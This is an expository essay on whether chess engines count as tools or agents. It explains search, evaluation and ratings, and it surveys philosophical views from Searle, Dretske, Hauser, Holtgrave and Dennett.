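# Are chess engines tools or agents?

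## How chess engines work and what the question asks

A chess engine is a computer program that takes a chess position and returns a move, or a score that estimates which side stands better. It usually relies on a separate program to display the board and pass positions back and forth. Engines run on phones and laptops, many are free, and the best have played far better than any human for years. Professionals use them to prepare openings, commentators consult them during broadcasts, and amateurs use them to find their mistakes after a game.

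People describe chess engines both as tools and as agents, and these descriptions are in tension. A tool is something that a person uses to reach her own ends and that has no ends of its own. An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, and it seems natural to say that an engine is trying to win. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much more an agent needs, and some would rather treat the player and the engine together as the thing that acts. Much of the disagreement depends on how the program gets from a position to a move.

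### From a position to a move

The rules of chess fix which moves are legal in any position, and an engine starts by listing them. For each one it lists the opponent's legal replies, then the answers to those replies, and so builds a branching tree of possible continuations. Players call a single move by one side a ply. Working through the tree before settling on a move is called search. ("Choosing" a move means only, for now, that the program outputs one legal move and not another. Whether it chooses in any richer sense is part of the dispute.)

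The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, in 1950. The historian Ensmenger recounts his reasoning in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). Every game must end in a win, a draw or a loss, so in principle one could start from the end-points of the game tree and work backward to the best move in any position. In practice the tree is too large. Ensmenger takes an average of 38 legal moves per ply and 84 plies per game, which gives 38^84 continuations, a number more than 130 digits long. Four plies alone produce about two million. An engine therefore has to stop somewhere short of the end, and it needs another way to judge the positions where it stops.

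An engine's evaluation function gives a position a score. By convention, the unit is roughly one pawn, and a positive score favours White. A crude evaluation function counts only material. It assigns 9 points to a queen, 5 to a rook, 3 to a bishop or knight and 1 to a pawn, then subtracts Black's total from White's. Better ones also account for exposed kings, weak pawns, active pieces and many other features.

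Suppose White has three legal moves, Black has two replies to each, and the engine searches two plies deep. The scores in this example are invented.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a defended pawn | −8.0 | +1.0 | −8.0 |
| Knight comes into play | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Pawn advances | −0.4 | +2.0 | −0.4 |

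In the top row, Black's first reply captures the queen, so White has won a pawn but lost nine points' worth of material. In the second reply, Black overlooks the queen and White keeps the pawn. The engine uses a rule called minimax to turn these six scores into a decision. Low scores favor Black, so minimax values each of White's moves at the lowest score in its row. The engine then returns the move with the highest of these values, which here is the knight move. The pawn advance leads to the highest score in the table, +2.0, but only if Black blunders.

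A deeper search repeats the same alternation. The value V(p) of a position p is the evaluation function's score if the search stops there. Otherwise, V(p) is the largest V among the next positions when White is to move, and the smallest when Black is to move.

The engine can skip much of this work. Once it has found that the knight move guarantees +0.3, it can rule out the pawn advance as soon as it finds one reply that scores −0.4, without scoring the other reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, cannot change the answer. Engines also skip moves using rules of thumb, which are riskier but usually right. The philosopher van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, gives the example of searching for checkmate by looking first at the moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. He thought good machine chess depended less on examining huge numbers of continuations than on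 being able to ignore most of them.

### Three families of engine

What separates one kind of engine from another is mainly where the evaluation comes from, and how much search goes with it.

For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the evaluation by hand. Strong players explained what they knew about piece values, pawn structures and methods of attack, and programmers turned it into explicit rules, as the sociologist Anicker described in *When machines take over* (2025). IBM's Deep Blue was the most famous product of this method. Its team included an international grandmaster, and its 256 purpose-built processors could consider almost a quarter of a billion moves a second by van Gelder's account, though a rough calculation by Ensmenger assumes only a million. In 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York (a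 draw counts as half a point). No world champion had lost a match to a machine before, and Kasparov suspected that a human had helped Deep Blue.

A hand-written evaluation can include only what experts can put into words. In 2017, the company DeepMind avoided that limit with AlphaZero, a program that was given the rules of chess but no human advice on judging positions. It learned by playing against itself (self-play), starting with random moves. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusted the numbers inside a neural network, which is a large mathematical function, so that the network's outputs better matched the results of the games.

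AlphaZero's network has two outputs. One estimates the likely result from a given position and so serves as an evaluation function. The other, called the policy, assigns a probability to each legal move and so ranks the moves worth considering. AlphaZero then concentrates its search on lines that the policy favours and that have scored well so far, rather than searching every line to a similar depth. It plays the move that it has explored most. During training, when the search prefers a move that the policy had ranked low, the network is adjusted to give that move a higher probability.

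AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, in a match. According to Anicker, volunteers then built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with the same design, and in 2019 it also outperformed the best conventional engine while calculating about a thousand times fewer moves.

Stockfish is a volunteer project, free to download, and it now belongs to a third family. In 2020 its developers kept the deep, fast search but replaced much of the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network, an idea that came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's release notes for version 12 describe the network as "efficiently updatable". A single move changes only a few squares, so the program can adjust its previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The early combined version examined more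 than 50 million positions a second, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. The developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, according to the notes for that release.

The families have since mixed further. The developers trained the network for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions. According to the release notes, a strong Leela network had rescored all of them. So Stockfish, today's best-known search engine, gets its judgement partly from a network of the self-play family. People still write the search code, select the training data and test each change before they accept it.

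### How strong the engines are

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, numbers from which one can calculate the expected score between two players. If the gap is a player's own rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. For a player rated 700 points below the opponent, the gap is −700, so the exponent is 700/400 = 1.75. Ten to the power 1.75 is about 56, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 56), or about 0.017. The weaker player can expect about 1.7 points from 100 games, which might mean three or four draws and no wins.

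Magnus Carlsen leads the December 2026 rating list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). One of the best-known lists for engines comes from CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers. Its 16 May list for fast games is based on almost two million games between 2,782 programs. Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, came first with 3792. Two major versions of Stockfish have followed. Its developers rate version 19 up to 44 points above version 18, and by the rating formula, an engine with a lead of 44 rating points should score about 56 out of 100 in a 100-game match.

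Carlsen's rating of 2804 and the engine's 3792 come from different lists, so the 988-point difference cannot be used to predict that he would score about a third of a point in 100 games. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating on the engine list would leave each prediction on it unchanged. Ratings on two lists can be compared only if enough games connect the two groups of players, and the games behind CCRL's list are all between programs. The website Lichess likewise warns its users against comparing ratings from different chess servers.

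Even among engines, ratings depend on the list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and 264 points lower, at 3829, in Chess324, another variant with altered starting positions. On the Fischer Random list, an engine named Reckless is rated 8 points above Stockfish, which is within the margin of error.

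Nobody doubts that the best engine is stronger than the best human, but the exact gap is unknown. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on a four-core processor, could match the human champion even if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game. The estimate did not come from a match, but Stockfish has become much stronger since then. Anicker writes that no elite player could now hope to win a single game against the best engine.

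### Outperforming, extending, acting

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Van Gelder found two camps that drew opposite conclusions from the machine's superiority. Alarmists saw Deep Blue as the first of an army of superhuman intellects, while deflationists saw it as an overgrown cash register and thought the match about as interesting as a contest between a pole-vaulter and a helicopter. Both camps move directly from the machine's win to a view about what sort of thing it is.

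Asking whether chess engines are tools or agents can conflate at least three questions: whether the machine outperforms people, whether it extends someone's ability, and whether it acts. These questions are distinct, since a crane or a pocket calculator can outperform people and extend its user's ability without acting in the sense that an agent does.

A crane can lift more than any human. When an operator uses it to set a steel beam where she wants it, the crane extends what she can do. If the brake fails and the wind swings the beam across the site, the crane is still moving a load that no person could move, but it no longer extends anyone's ability. However strong the crane is, it extends the operator's ability only when the beam goes where she intends. In either case, most people wouldn't say that the crane acted in the sense that the operator did.

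A calculator is a closer comparison to a chess engine than a crane is, because it does a job that people do in their heads. It is better at long division than nearly everyone. It clearly extends the ability of an engineer who knows which calculation she needs, but less clearly that of a pupil who copies its answers into his homework and still cannot divide. Hardly anyone thinks a calculator is an agent that wants to get the answer right, although its internal steps resemble a person's working more than a crane's winch resembles an arm.

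Either answer to the question about performance therefore leaves the other two questions open. A beginner who loses every game acts just as fully as a champion does. Similarly, if engines act at all, a weak engine that loses to children presumably does too. Raising an engine's rating by 500 points would not make it act if it did not already.

Van Gelder argued that Deep Blue had real intelligence within chess, because it used chess knowledge to pick out promising moves, but none outside it. Even if he was right, it would not follow that Deep Blue had purposes of its own, because his argument is about how well the machine selects its moves, not whose purposes those moves serve.

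Shannon wrote in 1950 that a machine that played good chess would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". The same choice arises with "acting", since chess engines can act under one well-established definition but not under another, narrower one.

### Two definitions of an agent

The broad definition of an agent comes from computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook for decades, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A sensor can be a camera or a stream of keystrokes, and an actuator can be a motor or a line of text on a screen. A chess engine qualifies because it receives a position and returns a move, which changes the next position it receives.

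Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent also covers many other things, including thermostats and pocket calculators, which take in key presses and display a result. Russell and Norvig accept this. They remark that a calculator could be described as an agent, but that the description would hardly help anyone understand it. They offer the notion as a way of analysing systems, not of sorting everything into agents and non-agents. Calling Stockfish an agent in their sense is therefore compatible with calling it a tool.

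Philosophers usually hold that to act is to do something for a reason, and that a reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. This view, which they call the standard account, owes most to Donald Davidson's essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose a player pushes her king's pawn two squares because she wants control of the centre and believes the push will give it to her. If her sleeve had caught the pawn and dragged it to the same square, the board would look identical, but she would not have acted. The difference is that her desire and belief caused the first movement but would have played no part in the second.

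The causal part of the standard account is easy to apply to an engine. In the worked example, the score of +0.3 and the rule that selects the highest minimum cause the knight move, and changing either may produce a different move. It is harder to decide whether the score is a belief and the rule is a desire, because the account does not by itself specify what a thing must be like to have beliefs and desires. Someone who takes them to be states of a mind that grasps what chess is and has some stake in the result will answer that the engine has neither, so its moves are no more actions than the sleeve's. Someone who thinks a belief is any state that tracks how things stand and steers behaviour accordingly can answer that +0.3 fits that description well enough.

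## The view that a chess engine is a tool

People who regard a chess engine as a tool usually deny that the score of +0.3 is a belief or that the rule for picking the highest minimum is a desire. They think those belong to the person who runs the program, and that the program serves her purposes much as a dishwasher does. They can accept that it finds better moves than she could. Some of their arguments concern what happens inside the machine, and others what people do with it.

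### Getting the moves without playing

The philosopher John Preston, in *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?*, classifies computers as "replacing-technologies", machines that deliver the product of a human activity by a different process, without the activity itself taking place. A dishwasher, for example, produces clean plates although nobody scrubs them. Older machines mostly replaced physical effort, while computers mostly replace work that used to require thought.

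Preston mentions chess only once, in a list of things that people say computers do, but his argument easily extends to it. Playing chess consists of things a player does on purpose, such as considering a capture, weighing the risk to her king and deciding on a move. An engine reaches its move by a process that contains no purposeful steps, so it does not play chess, even though it produces the moves that playing would have produced.

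Preston gives two reasons for the premise about the engine. The first is that everything a computer does breaks down into mechanical steps, such as reading a symbol, erasing it and writing another, whereas a human action breaks down only into simpler actions that the person still does on purpose. Castling consists of moving the king and then the rook, and the player means to do both. The second reason is that words for mental states apply in groups, so anyone who can want to win can also hope, fear and regret. Nobody seriously believes that Stockfish regrets a pawn move, so on this argument it doesn't want to win either.

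Preston thinks people talk about computers in mental terms because the machines replace thinking and because few people know how they work. The system that controls a car's engine is a computer too, but it never replaced anyone's thinking, and nobody says it ponders. The word "computer" may also have misled people, because in Alan Turing's day it meant a person who did computations. Preston suggests that if the machines had a different name, people would naturally describe them as devices that computers, in that older sense, use.

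Preston's contrast between human and machine is open to question, because a human action can also be broken down into events that involve no intention. When a player castles, her muscles contract and her neurons fire, but no neuron intends to castle. Preston could reply that these events merely happen in her body while she acts and are not parts of her action. But someone could also say that erasing a symbol merely happens in the processor while the engine chooses a move and is not part of choosing it. Preston therefore needs a further reason to break down what the program does further than what the player does.

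Another difficulty is that the product, a win at chess, seems to require two players, whereas plates are clean however they got that way. If Deep Blue did not play in 1997, then Kasparov lost either to the IBM team that used it or to nobody, and it is reasonable to say that he lost to the team. But the almost two million games behind the CCRL rating list had programs on both sides, and the volunteers who ran them had no need to care which side won. It would be odd to say that the volunteers spent years playing against themselves. Preston would probably have to say that nobody played these games, which is consistent but hard to accept for anyone who thinks of them as games of chess.

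### What the symbols mean

The philosopher John Searle gave a different reason for denying that an engine plays chess as a person does. In a 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, he disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that one could describe Deep Blue as thinking through the implications of each move. Searle argued that the machine contained only symbols, which its programmers used to represent pieces and moves. Nothing in the machine made the symbols represent chess, he said, and they could just as well have represented baseball plays or dance steps.

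Searle illustrated the point with a thought experiment called the "Chess Room", quoted in ImperialViolet's critical blog post *Jon Searle* (2002). A man who does not know chess sits in a locked room. People pass him slips of paper with marks on them, and he looks up the marks in a rule book and passes other marks back. The marks represent chess positions and moves, and the book is so good that he wins. People outside conclude that he understands chess, but he does not even know that he is playing a game.

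Searle argues that a program handles symbols according to their form alone, and that handling symbols in this way does not reveal what they mean. On his view, then, running a chess program cannot by itself produce an understanding of chess. The standard account of action supplies the further step needed to conclude that an engine does not act. On this account, a player who takes a knight because she wants to be a piece ahead must have a thought about the knight. If nothing in the engine is about knights, the engine cannot take one for that reason.

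Kurzweil answered that the man is only one component, like a computer's central processor, and that any understanding would be spread across the rule book and the huge pile of notes he would have to make. He pointed out that he understands English although none of his neurons do. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in his *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, gave a similar reply about a room that holds conversations instead of playing chess. He estimated that it would take a person about 50,000 years of rote work to generate one second of intelligent conversation, and he placed the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. Chess is less demanding, but a man who examined one position a second, without a break, would still need more than six years to examine the positions Deep Blue considered in a second.

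Searle replied that if the man cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, neither can the whole system, however many steps it takes. He compared the computer to his pocket calculator, which is better than he is at producing answers, but that does not give it the conscious thoughts he has when he does a sum. He allowed that an artificial machine might one day share the brain's power to cause consciousness, but denied that shuffling symbols would be enough to guarantee it.

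Neither reply gives much support to the view that existing chess engines are agents. Moravec thought a system gets an inner life when it can attribute beliefs and feelings to itself, which Stockfish cannot do. Kurzweil said he had discussed Deep Blue mainly to show how differently people and machines approach chess.

ImperialViolet makes an objection that bears more directly on chess. Someone is still playing chess if she renames the pieces, replaces them with numbered bits of paper, or gets rid of the board and remembers the position as a list of numbers. It is unclear, then, how a computer that stores the position as numbers is so different. Searle could answer that she remembers what the numbers stand for, but in chess they don't stand for much. The word "dog" refers to animals that exist whether or not anyone speaks English, whereas a knight is whatever moves and captures as the rules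 say a knight does. If a set of dance steps obeyed every rule that Deep Blue's symbols obeyed, the dancers would be playing chess.

An engine that tracks the legal moves and their consequences captures more of what chess symbols mean than the Chess Room suggests. But it does not understand that chess is a game with an opponent, or that winning has a point.

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Machines and the Mental* (1985), without relying on consciousness, that computers lack something essential to rational agents. His critic Larry Hauser sets out the argument in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005), an exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport. According to the argument, a person's belief that dogs are animals is about dogs because the sight and sound of real dogs helped to produce it, or could bring it to mind. A computer that stores the sentence "dogs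 are animals" has no such connection with dogs. Dretske required that at least some of a system's symbols be actual signs of the conditions they stand for.

Hauser thought this requirement was too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books full of words for things she had never seen or heard. No one can see or hear numbers. If counting connects the word "two" with the world, then a person with no outside sensation could still count her breaths, and Hauser suggested that a calculator could count key presses. Rapaport doubted that a pocket calculator can count anything, but he thought the links between its buttons, circuits and display were enough.

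A chess engine connected to an electronic board has a better claim than the calculator. When a player moves her bishop, the engine's record of the position changes too, so its symbol for the bishop reliably indicates where the bishop is. That seems to satisfy the requirement in Hauser's quotation. However, Dretske also held, in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them. The bishop's square affects which move the engine returns, but the connection to the board doesn't establish whether the square matters to the engine.

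Hauser argued that his calculator thinks because calculating is thinking and his calculator calculates. He considered several things that a calculator might lack, namely consciousness, autonomy, meaning and a wide enough range of other mental abilities. He argued that each requirement either would exclude people too, was impossible to check in anyone but oneself, or had no clear justification. One could argue in the same way that a chess engine thinks, because a person who fills in the small minimax table by hand is thinking about which move to make, and an engine that fills in the same table follows the same procedure.

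Rapaport agreed with Hauser that a calculator thinks, but only in a weak sense of "thinking" that requires just one mental ability. He thought a calculator does not think in the strong sense, which requires all or most of the mental abilities that people have. Hauser denied that there were two senses. He wrote that Lake Michigan contains much more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense.

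Hauser is right to demand one standard for people and machines, and this weakens any quick argument that a chess engine is only a tool because it only manipulates symbols. But his argument does not show that the engine is an agent. He claimed only that his calculator has at least one mental state, and he expressly did not claim that it is a unified, conscious or autonomous self. Something could think in this limited sense and still do all its thinking for somebody else's purposes.

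### What people do with instruments

We say that a key opens a door and that the person turning the key opens it, but only the person has a reason for opening it. Dretske's 1986 paper relies on this distinction between what agents do with instruments and what the instruments themselves do. He even denied that computers do arithmetic, saying that they manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings.

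This leads to an argument that does not depend on how the engine works internally. When someone acts with an instrument, the action is theirs, and the instrument's operation is part of it. People run chess engines for their own purposes, such as preparing an opening or checking a finished game, so the engine's search is part of a person's action. "Stockfish found the winning move" can be true, but only in the way that "the key opened the door" is true.

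The treatment of cheating gives this argument some support. If a player secretly consults an engine on his phone during a game, the arbiter punishes the player, and nobody regards the engine as his accomplice.

But cheating also shows a difference between an engine and a key. The person with the key intended to open that door, which is exactly what the key did. The cheat intended to win and to play whatever move appeared on the screen, but neither he nor anyone else at the tournament picked that move from the dozens available. Rapaport raised a similar puzzle about calculators. Someone who never learned to add can add two numbers by pressing the right buttons, and can still truthfully say that he does not know how to add. Rapaport held that the calculator also calculates, because anything that carries out the procedure does.

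He was less sure how far this extends to simpler objects. He discussed a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, and a book of mathematical tables. He was tempted to draw the line between devices that run programs and texts that merely contain answers. The chess equivalent of a book of tables is the endgame tablebase, a set of files that gives the result with best play for every position with up to seven pieces. A player who looks up a move there gets perfect advice, and it is natural to say that she found the move in the file. If an engine's search produces the same move, it is much more tempting to say that the engine chose it. Yet the player does the same thing in both cases. She enters a position, reads off a move and uses it for her own purposes. Her role therefore cannot explain the difference, so it cannot show that the engine's role is merely that of a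 key.

One might instead trace the choice of move to the people who built the engine. The philosopher Deborah Johnson took a position of this kind in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She thought that computer systems meet most of the traditional conditions for moral agency but lack a crucial one, mental states. Even if they had mental states, she thought, they would not freely form intentions to act. But she did not consider them as morally neutral as rocks, because designers make a system respond to inputs in certain ways, and their intentions remain part of whatever people later do with it. In her view the designer, the system and the user all contribute to the action, and all three deserve moral scrutiny.

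A chess engine on a phone, for instance, may have a setting that makes it play badly enough for a child to win. When it leaves a rook undefended on that setting, it carries out its designers' decision to let children win. Johnson's account explains how such a move can express a purpose even though the program has none. It also allows someone to criticise a program built to help people cheat without holding the program responsible.

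Johnson's account is less informative about particular moves by a strong engine. DeepMind's team intended AlphaZero to win, but they didn't tell it which positions to prefer. If AlphaZero gives up a bishop for an attack, it carries only their general intention to win at chess. Johnson does not need the designers to have intended each move, since designers can intend a machine to produce results that they cannot list. But her account then attributes the designers' purpose to the program as a whole and leaves open how to describe the selection of this move.

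### A grandmaster who knows her engine

In *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), David Holtgrave, a philosopher who writes mainly about AI in the arts, is willing to assume that someone can define a sense of "agent" that fits an AI program. He asks what calling the program an agent adds when a human agent is already involved. If a person misuses a toaster and burns her hair, saying that the toaster acted explains nothing.

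Holtgrave's main example is a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. When the painter asks for a single line, they get the line they wanted. When they ask for a whole painting, the result is often a surprise or a failure. Over time they learn to give more detailed instructions and learn what results to expect, until they can use the robot as readily as a brush. A visitor who sees the robot at work thinks that there are two agents and that the robot did most of the painting, and complains that the picture is not really the painter's. Holtgrave thinks that a visitor with the painter's practical knowledge would have to agree that the painter had painted the picture with the robot. He also thinks that any flaw in the picture would be the painter's mistake in using the robot.

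The example assumes that we should posit a second agent only if it explains something that the human agent leaves unexplained. A result that the human did not intend seems to need such an explanation, but someone who knows the device well can attribute it to poor handling or chance. She therefore has no need to posit a second agent, and those who still see one don't know how to use the device.

A grandmaster preparing for a match is in a similar position to the painter. At first her engine frustrates her, because it recommends an opening that leads to a dull draw, and its recommendation changes when she lets it run longer. After a few months she has learned to distrust its first choice after a short search, and she knows that it can show a healthy advantage in a blocked position that neither side can win. She also knows that its evaluations are based on strong replies and don't account for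 how hard a move is for a human to answer, so she has it list its five best moves and explores the third or fourth herself. In the match she plays a surprising knight move, and a spectator says that the engine beat her opponent. She can fairly reply that she prepared the move with the engine, and she would have blamed her preparation if the move had failed.

But the painter knew roughly what picture she wanted, whereas the grandmaster uses the engine because she does not know which move she wants. Stockfish is much stronger than she is, so she cannot foresee its moves in difficult positions, however well she knows how it tends to play.

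Holtgrave can answer part of this, because he requires only sufficient practical knowledge, not perfect knowledge. A photographer doesn't need to understand the physics of her camera, and someone who throws dice can intend a random result without sharing the action with the dice. Similarly, the grandmaster can intend to get the best move the engine can find, whatever it turns out to be. Kasparov's experience also fits Holtgrave's diagnosis. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he describes sensing intelligence behind a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue, until he learned that the machine had calculated as far as the moves that won the pawn back.

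Still, the engine's surprises, unlike those of dice, are nearly always improvements. When the engine's move differs from the one the grandmaster expected, she usually hasn't mishandled the software. She lacked knowledge of chess that practice with the software could not have fully supplied. To explain why the engine returned the knight move, she would have to mention what the move achieves, perhaps that it wins a rook eight moves later. Holtgrave's distinction between good handling, bad handling and chance leaves out this explanation.

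That objection weakens his account of why people see agency in machines, but it does not show that the engine is an agent. An engineer who multiplies two long numbers on a calculator cannot predict the result either, and hardly anyone takes that as a sign of agency. If the engine differs from the calculator, it must be because its output requires a different kind of explanation, not just because it surprises the user.

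Practical knowledge also doesn't distinguish devices from people. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game, though he got out of trouble in one only by offering a sacrifice that the machine should have refused. Grandmasters exploit the habits of human rivals in the same way, and a rival who always accepts sacrifices is still an agent. Holtgrave discusses a labourer on a building site, who can be both an agent and a tool. He says that if the building fails, it is implausible to explain the failure by the managers' lack of practical knowledge about the labourer. That seems right in most cases, but the reason is that the labourer has his own beliefs and intentions. Holtgrave must therefore assume that the machine's agency is weaker than the labourer's before he can claim that the user's knowledge removes it.

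### Knowing what an engine is for

Holtgrave supports his view with the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that one cannot recognise a tool from its physical properties alone. A flower has a size and a colour, but it makes no sense to ask what it is for. A hammer is for driving nails, the nails are for joining boards, the boards are for making walls, and the walls keep out the weather. On this account, one finds out whether an engine is a tool by looking at its place among other things that people use, not at what goes on inside it. An engine is for evaluating positions, the evaluations are for preparing openings, and the openings are for winning tournaments.

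This explains well enough how an engine can be a tool even though it works so differently from a hammer. But knowing what a device is for is not enough to make it one's own tool. In 1997 Kasparov knew that IBM had built Deep Blue to beat him, but that did not make it his tool. If it was anyone's tool, it was IBM's. A beginner may know that an engine is for finding good moves and still be unable to improve with it, because she does not know what to do with an advantage of +0.3. Holtgrave would agree about the beginner, since he thinks that proper use requires practical knowledge of both the device and its setting.

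Users also don't need to share the designer's idea of what a device is for. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) discusses two examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a person who buys an old iron to use as a doorstop and another who anchors a boat with a mainframe computer. Similarly, hardware reviewers run Stockfish to measure a processor's speed, with no interest in the moves. The designer's purpose matters more for working out what an object was made to do. The paper mentions some Babylonian vessels that seem, from what they could do, to have been made for generating electricity. Asking what their makers could have known and wanted leads to a better answer.

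An engine is someone's tool, then, if she uses it for an end of her own, whether or not its designers had that end in mind. By this test most chess engines are tools most of the time. But the bricklayer on Holtgrave's building site passes the test too. The builder uses him to put up a wall, yet he is also an agent, because he wants to be paid and to get home in time for dinner. To show that a chess engine is only a tool, one would have to show that it has no ends of its own, which doesn't follow from what its users want from it.

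## The view that an engine is an agent if goals explain its play

One way to judge whether an engine has goals is to see whether attributing goals to it helps people explain or predict its moves. Dennett (1971) took this approach in *Intentional Systems*, using a chess-playing computer as his main example. He called something an intentional system if people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The standard account of action doesn't specify what a thing must be like to have beliefs and desires, and Dennett's test is one way to fill that gap. He wrote about intentional systems rather than agents, but someone who accepts the standard account can use his test as a criterion of agency. By that criterion, an engine acts if its goals and information explain what it does.

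### Three ways to predict a move

Dennett imagined someone playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. She could adopt what he called the physical stance and use the laws of physics to work out the move from the machine's electrical state. This would work in principle, but it would take enormous labour. In practice, people mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that a machine won't respond because it is unplugged.

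She could instead adopt the design stance and predict the move from how the machine is designed to work. If she had the program, she could follow its instructions by hand. For the small minimax table given earlier, she would predict the knight move without knowing anything about the chips. Her prediction would fail only if part of the machine malfunctioned.

The third option is the intentional stance. The player treats the computer as having goals and information, and works out the most rational move given both. If she has left her queen where a bishop can take it for nothing, she predicts that the bishop will take it. She can do this without knowing the program, but she has to assume that the computer is well designed and working properly. A weakness in the design can therefore make her prediction wrong even if nothing has broken.

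Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player. Practice with the machine would not have cured this ignorance, unlike the kind that Holtgrave blamed for talk of machine agency. Dennett admitted that predictions made by treating the machine this way were precarious. The best move might depend on whether the computer had information about its opponent's habits, such as a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, and the opponent might be worse than the computer at finding good moves. But he thought the predictions came true often enough to be useful, and he gave the programmers credit for that.

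Engines have since become so strong that no human can reliably predict Stockfish's next move in a complicated position, but the intentional stance still supports other predictions. Someone playing it who knows only that it is trying to win can predict that it won't give its queen away for nothing, that it will play a checkmate in two moves if there is one, and that it will beat her. She can be more certain of losing than an opponent in 1971 could have been, though less able to predict how. Afterwards, the goal of winning can explain moves she could not have foreseen, like the grandmaster's knight move that wins a rook eight moves later.

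### Beliefs, or something that works like them

Dennett thought it misguided to worry whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. His definition requires only that we can predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it. A sceptic who calls them an "information store" and "goal specifications" instead will make the same predictions.

Dennett did require that the information be able to guide action, not merely be stored. Someone who owns an encyclopaedia in a language they can't read possesses the information in it but can't use it to guide what they do. An engine does use its record of the position to choose a move. Dennett's requirement is weaker than Searle's because an engine can meet it without anything in the machine understanding what the record means.

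The intentional stance also doesn't depend on what the computer is made of, where it came from, or whether it is conscious. Nobody has to adopt it, and the same person can switch between stances. She thinks about the machine's goals when playing against it, its design when programming it, and its wiring when repairing it. Dennett added that the computer's rationality was "pinched and artificial" because it only played chess, and that people need not regard it as they would a conscious creature.

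Under the 1971 argument, therefore, the computer need not want to win in the way its opponent does to be an intentional system, and it is one only in relation to someone trying to predict it. By this standard an engine easily counts as an agent, perhaps too easily for us to learn much about the engine from calling it one.

Dennett himself thought that explanations in terms of goals were incomplete. If a theorist says that part of a system reads a message or weighs an option, she relies on what he called a loan of intelligence. She must then explain how simpler mechanisms do the job without a reader or weigher inside them. Programmers have given this explanation in full for chess engines. For example, they can replace "it weighs up the replies" with a description of the minimax rule.

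Dennett expected science to explain human intelligence in terms of the brain's design, and to explain that design by natural selection. So if a complete account of an engine's mechanism showed that it never had any goals, as someone who sees the engine as only a tool may argue, a similar account of the brain would threaten to show that we have none either.

### Room for mistakes

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) objected that Dennett's theory leaves no room for ordinary mistakes. According to Stich, the theory holds that a system believes what it ought to believe, including everything that follows from its other beliefs. People fall well short of that. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat. This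 ordinary explanation in terms of what someone believes and wants makes no sense for an ideally rational system, which would never get a sum wrong.

The difficulty is especially clear in chess, where the rules determine the result of every position with best play. An ideally rational system that believed the rules would know before the first move whether White can force a win. No engine can work that out. By this standard, every engine that stops its search before the end of the game is irrational, and it would be incoherent to say that an engine overlooked a draw.

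Stich found two answers in Dennett's writings. One is to stop attributing beliefs where rationality fails and to predict mistakes from the design stance instead. A programmer who knows that an engine always stops searching after 12 plies can predict that it will miss a threat that only appears on the 13th. Dennett admitted that people also predict mistakes in everyday terms, as when one chess player tells another that the opponent will forget about a knight once the queen has moved. He regarded such predictions as loose generalisations that would become design-stance or physical-stance predictions if anyone supported them rigorously.

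The other answer is to start from the ideal of rationality and correct it by experience. Dennett had doubts about this, and compared fixing a permitted level of irrationality to adding a rule that a chess game is legal if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves. He later granted that people constantly make such corrections, but insisted that they make them within a framework of rationality. In his 1971 paper, he had already described a player who starts with a high opinion of the computer's rationality and lowers it when flaws appear.

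The second answer seems good enough for chess engines. A player can think of an engine as trying to win, seeing everything within 12 plies, and judging crudely beyond that. This still explains the engine's play by its goals and information, and it lets her say that the engine overlooked something. But it also uses some knowledge of the engine's design, so the two stances are less separate in practice than Dennett's definitions suggest.

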